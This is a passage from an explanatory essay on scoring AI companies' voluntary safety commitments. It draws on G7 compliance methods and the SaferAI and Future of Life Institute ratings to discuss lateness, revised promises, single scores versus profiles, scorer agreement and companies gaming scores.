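Vague wording isn't always a way of avoiding a duty. Chayes and Chayes point out that NATO's founding treaty is general and has lasted well, while very detailed rules create loopholes. But treaty partners can challenge each other's interpretations, whereas a company usually has the last word on what its voluntary promise means. Scorers should therefore write down how they interpret a vague promise before they know the outcome. In the audit case, "our models" could mean all three or only the most capable one, and a scorer who decides in June may be influenced by which one the auditor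 examined.

### What if the work is late?

The G7 method is more lenient than a pass-or-fail rule because it usually gives countries a year to comply, and longer for some promises. In 2009 the leaders of the G20, a larger group of economies, promised to phase out fossil-fuel subsidies over the "medium term". Scorers took this to mean five or six years and accepted slow progress until 2014. After that, a country scored +1 only if it had finished or was about to finish.

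Chayes and Chayes warn that a snapshot taken during a transition can make compliance look worse than it is. This is a good reason to be patient with large changes, such as rebuilding a data centre's security, but a poor excuse for missing a deadline the company set itself. The simplest solution is to record the number of days late separately from the score for the work. A late audit may still find something useful, and readers can decide how much the 166-day delay matters.

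### What if the promise changes first?

Suppose that in November the invented company changes "our models" to "our most capable model" and moves the deadline to 30 June. If the auditor examined that model, the company now fully complies with the revised text, but under the original text it is 166 days late and has covered a third of the models.

Scorers should publish both results, since a revision can be an honest correction or a way to avoid a recorded failure. SaferAI rescored companies that updated their frameworks during its study, which keeps the scores current. But readers have to compare old and new scores to see whether a company has weakened its promises, so scorers should keep every edition online.

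A related problem with the G7 method is that scorers count an unfinished promise as a new commitment if leaders repeat it at the next summit. A government can therefore get several attempts at the same promise, each with its own score.

### Credit for what would have happened anyway

G7 scorers don't require proof that a promise caused an action, so a government can get credit for meeting a commitment by chance. Actions from before the summit generally don't count, with a few exceptions. A budget announced shortly before the summit can count if a substantial part of the money is expected to be spent during the scoring period. A government that had already done everything the promise requires also gets full credit for leaving it in place, if it could have reversed it. Some promises are valuable mainly because they prevent a retreat, and promises made by AI companies under pressure from rivals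 could easily be among them.

These rules are reasonable for compliance but don't measure effect. If the invented company already paid for an audit of the same model every year, its promise changed nothing. Downs and colleagues suggest two rough ways to estimate what would have happened without a commitment: assume conduct would have stayed as it was on the day of signing, or project the earlier trend forward. Both can be wrong, for example if a company had been planning its first audit for months before it made the promise.

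A promise's ambition is easier to record than its effect. Juricevic (2000), in *Compliance with G8 Commitments*, scored ambition out of five, separately from compliance, and considered whether each commitment changed the status quo or merely continued it. An AI tracker could do the same on the day of the announcement, when the company's existing practice is easiest to document. The score wouldn't measure effect, but it would at least show which promises were easy.

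### A single score or a profile?

A single score is easy to compare and attracts attention. Investors and journalists can see at once which company ranks highest, and companies care about their reputation with staff and regulators. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* cites research suggesting that companies often respond to public evaluation. A single score also lets researchers test statistically whether, for example, promises with deadlines score higher than those without.

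A single overall score can hide important differences. SaferAI gave xAI and Microsoft similar overall scores, 16% and 18%. But xAI got 22% for identifying risks and 5% for treating them, while Microsoft got 7% and 28%, so the two companies need almost opposite advice.

A short profile avoids this problem. The table shows one for the audit case.

| Part of the profile | Question | Entry for the invented company |
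|---|---|---|
| Form | Did the company do the kind of thing it promised? | Yes, an outside auditor delivered a report |
| Timeliness | How late was it? | Auditor hired on time; report 166 days late |
| Coverage | How much of the promised work did it finish? | One of three models |
| Effect | What changed because of it? | Unknown |
| Strength of evidence | Who says so? | The company, in its own summary |

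The profile shows that readers should next ask when the auditor will examine the other two models and whether the company fixed anything in the first. The profile also prevents a company from presenting the hiring of an auditor as a finished audit. If the auditor later published the full report, the entry for evidence would improve even though nothing else had changed.

Reducing the profile to one number makes a company's score depend on decisions that are hard to defend. Suppose a company gets 100% for form, 0% for timeliness and 33% for coverage, and the measure's effect is unknown. The average is 44% if the scorer leaves out effect and 33% if the scorer counts it as zero. Leaving out effect and giving form twice the weight of each of the other two parts makes the average 58%.

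Profiles also have disadvantages. Thirty cases with five entries each make a table that few people will read, and a company's press office can quote the most flattering entry. The best compromise is to publish the profile and, for those who need one number, the share of the promised work that the company had finished by a stated date. For the audit, that is 0% on 31 December and 33% on 30 June. This number is easy to understand and follow over time, but it does not measure effect, so the profile should always appear beside it.

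### Do different scorers agree?

A score is of limited use if another careful person would give a different one. Wang and colleagues checked for this by comparing two people's separate answers, but a simple agreement rate can overstate how reliable the scores are. If both scorers answer "no" to 90% of the questions, they will agree on about 82% of them even if each chooses at random which questions get a "no". An agreement rate of 85% would then be barely better than chance.

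At SaferAI, one researcher scored three of the four categories and another scored the fourth. Two more then reviewed all the scores, and the team kept revising until little disagreement remained. That probably removed mistakes, but it doesn't show how much independent scorers would have disagreed, because the reviewers had already seen the first scores. SaferAI partly makes up for this by publishing its reasons and quotations for all 780 scores, so outsiders can check any of them.

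The Future of Life Institute keeps its experts' individual grades confidential. This may help them be frank, but readers can't tell whether a company got a C because everyone gave it a C or because half gave it a B and half a D. The institute could publish the spread for each grade without naming anyone. Small differences matter because the overall grades have sharp boundaries. OpenAI scored 2.28, just under the 2.3 needed for a C+, and the report gives it a C in the table and a C+ in the text.

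Clear rules probably help more than extra scorers. In the audit case, two scorers are likely to disagree about whether hiring an auditor counts as partial compliance, but much less likely to disagree about how many models the auditor covered. A profile of dates and counts therefore leaves less to judgement. Scorers will still often disagree about effect, and they should report those disagreements.

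### When companies aim for the score

Once a score affects a company's reputation, the company has a reason to improve it by the easiest means available, which for a text-based score is improving the text. SaferAI's researchers acknowledge that public assessment may encourage companies to make strong commitments mainly for their reputation. In principle, a company could reach 54% by copying its rivals' best commitments, without running any more tests.

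Scores are also harder to interpret when the scorer has helped the company being scored. SaferAI contributed to the framework of G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates, which then came third with 24%. SaferAI disclosed its contribution, and G42 may simply have received good advice. But a reader can't tell how much of the score reflects better risk management and how much reflects knowing what the scorers wanted.

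Companies can easily raise their scores on some of the Future of Life Institute's indicators. They get credit for answering the institute's own survey, which five of the nine did, and for signing voluntary commitments. The institute also tells each company how to raise its future scores with "relatively modest effort". This advice is useful if the suggested change makes models safer, as an independent audit might, but less useful if the company only has to publish a page about something it already does.

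Compliance scores also give companies a reason to promise less. A company that commits only to what it has already planned can expect a perfect record. Scoring ambition separately makes this tactic less attractive. Scorers can also change their indicators when companies learn to satisfy them with little effort, but that makes it harder to compare years. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, 2025) reports that the average transparency score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024. The new edition also added indicators and companies, so greater secrecy may not fully explain the fall.

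Relying on companies to describe their own progress makes these problems worse. Partnership on AI has invited organisations to document their actions on a new Global AI Progress Hub, which should make promises easier to find, but the entries will need outside checks. One check that takes fairly little effort is to publish the questions in advance and choose at random, after the deadline, which companies and models to examine closely. The hypothetical company could then no longer count on outsiders examining the one model it had audited. This would only work if companies let the inspectors in, which a voluntary promise doesn't oblige them to do.
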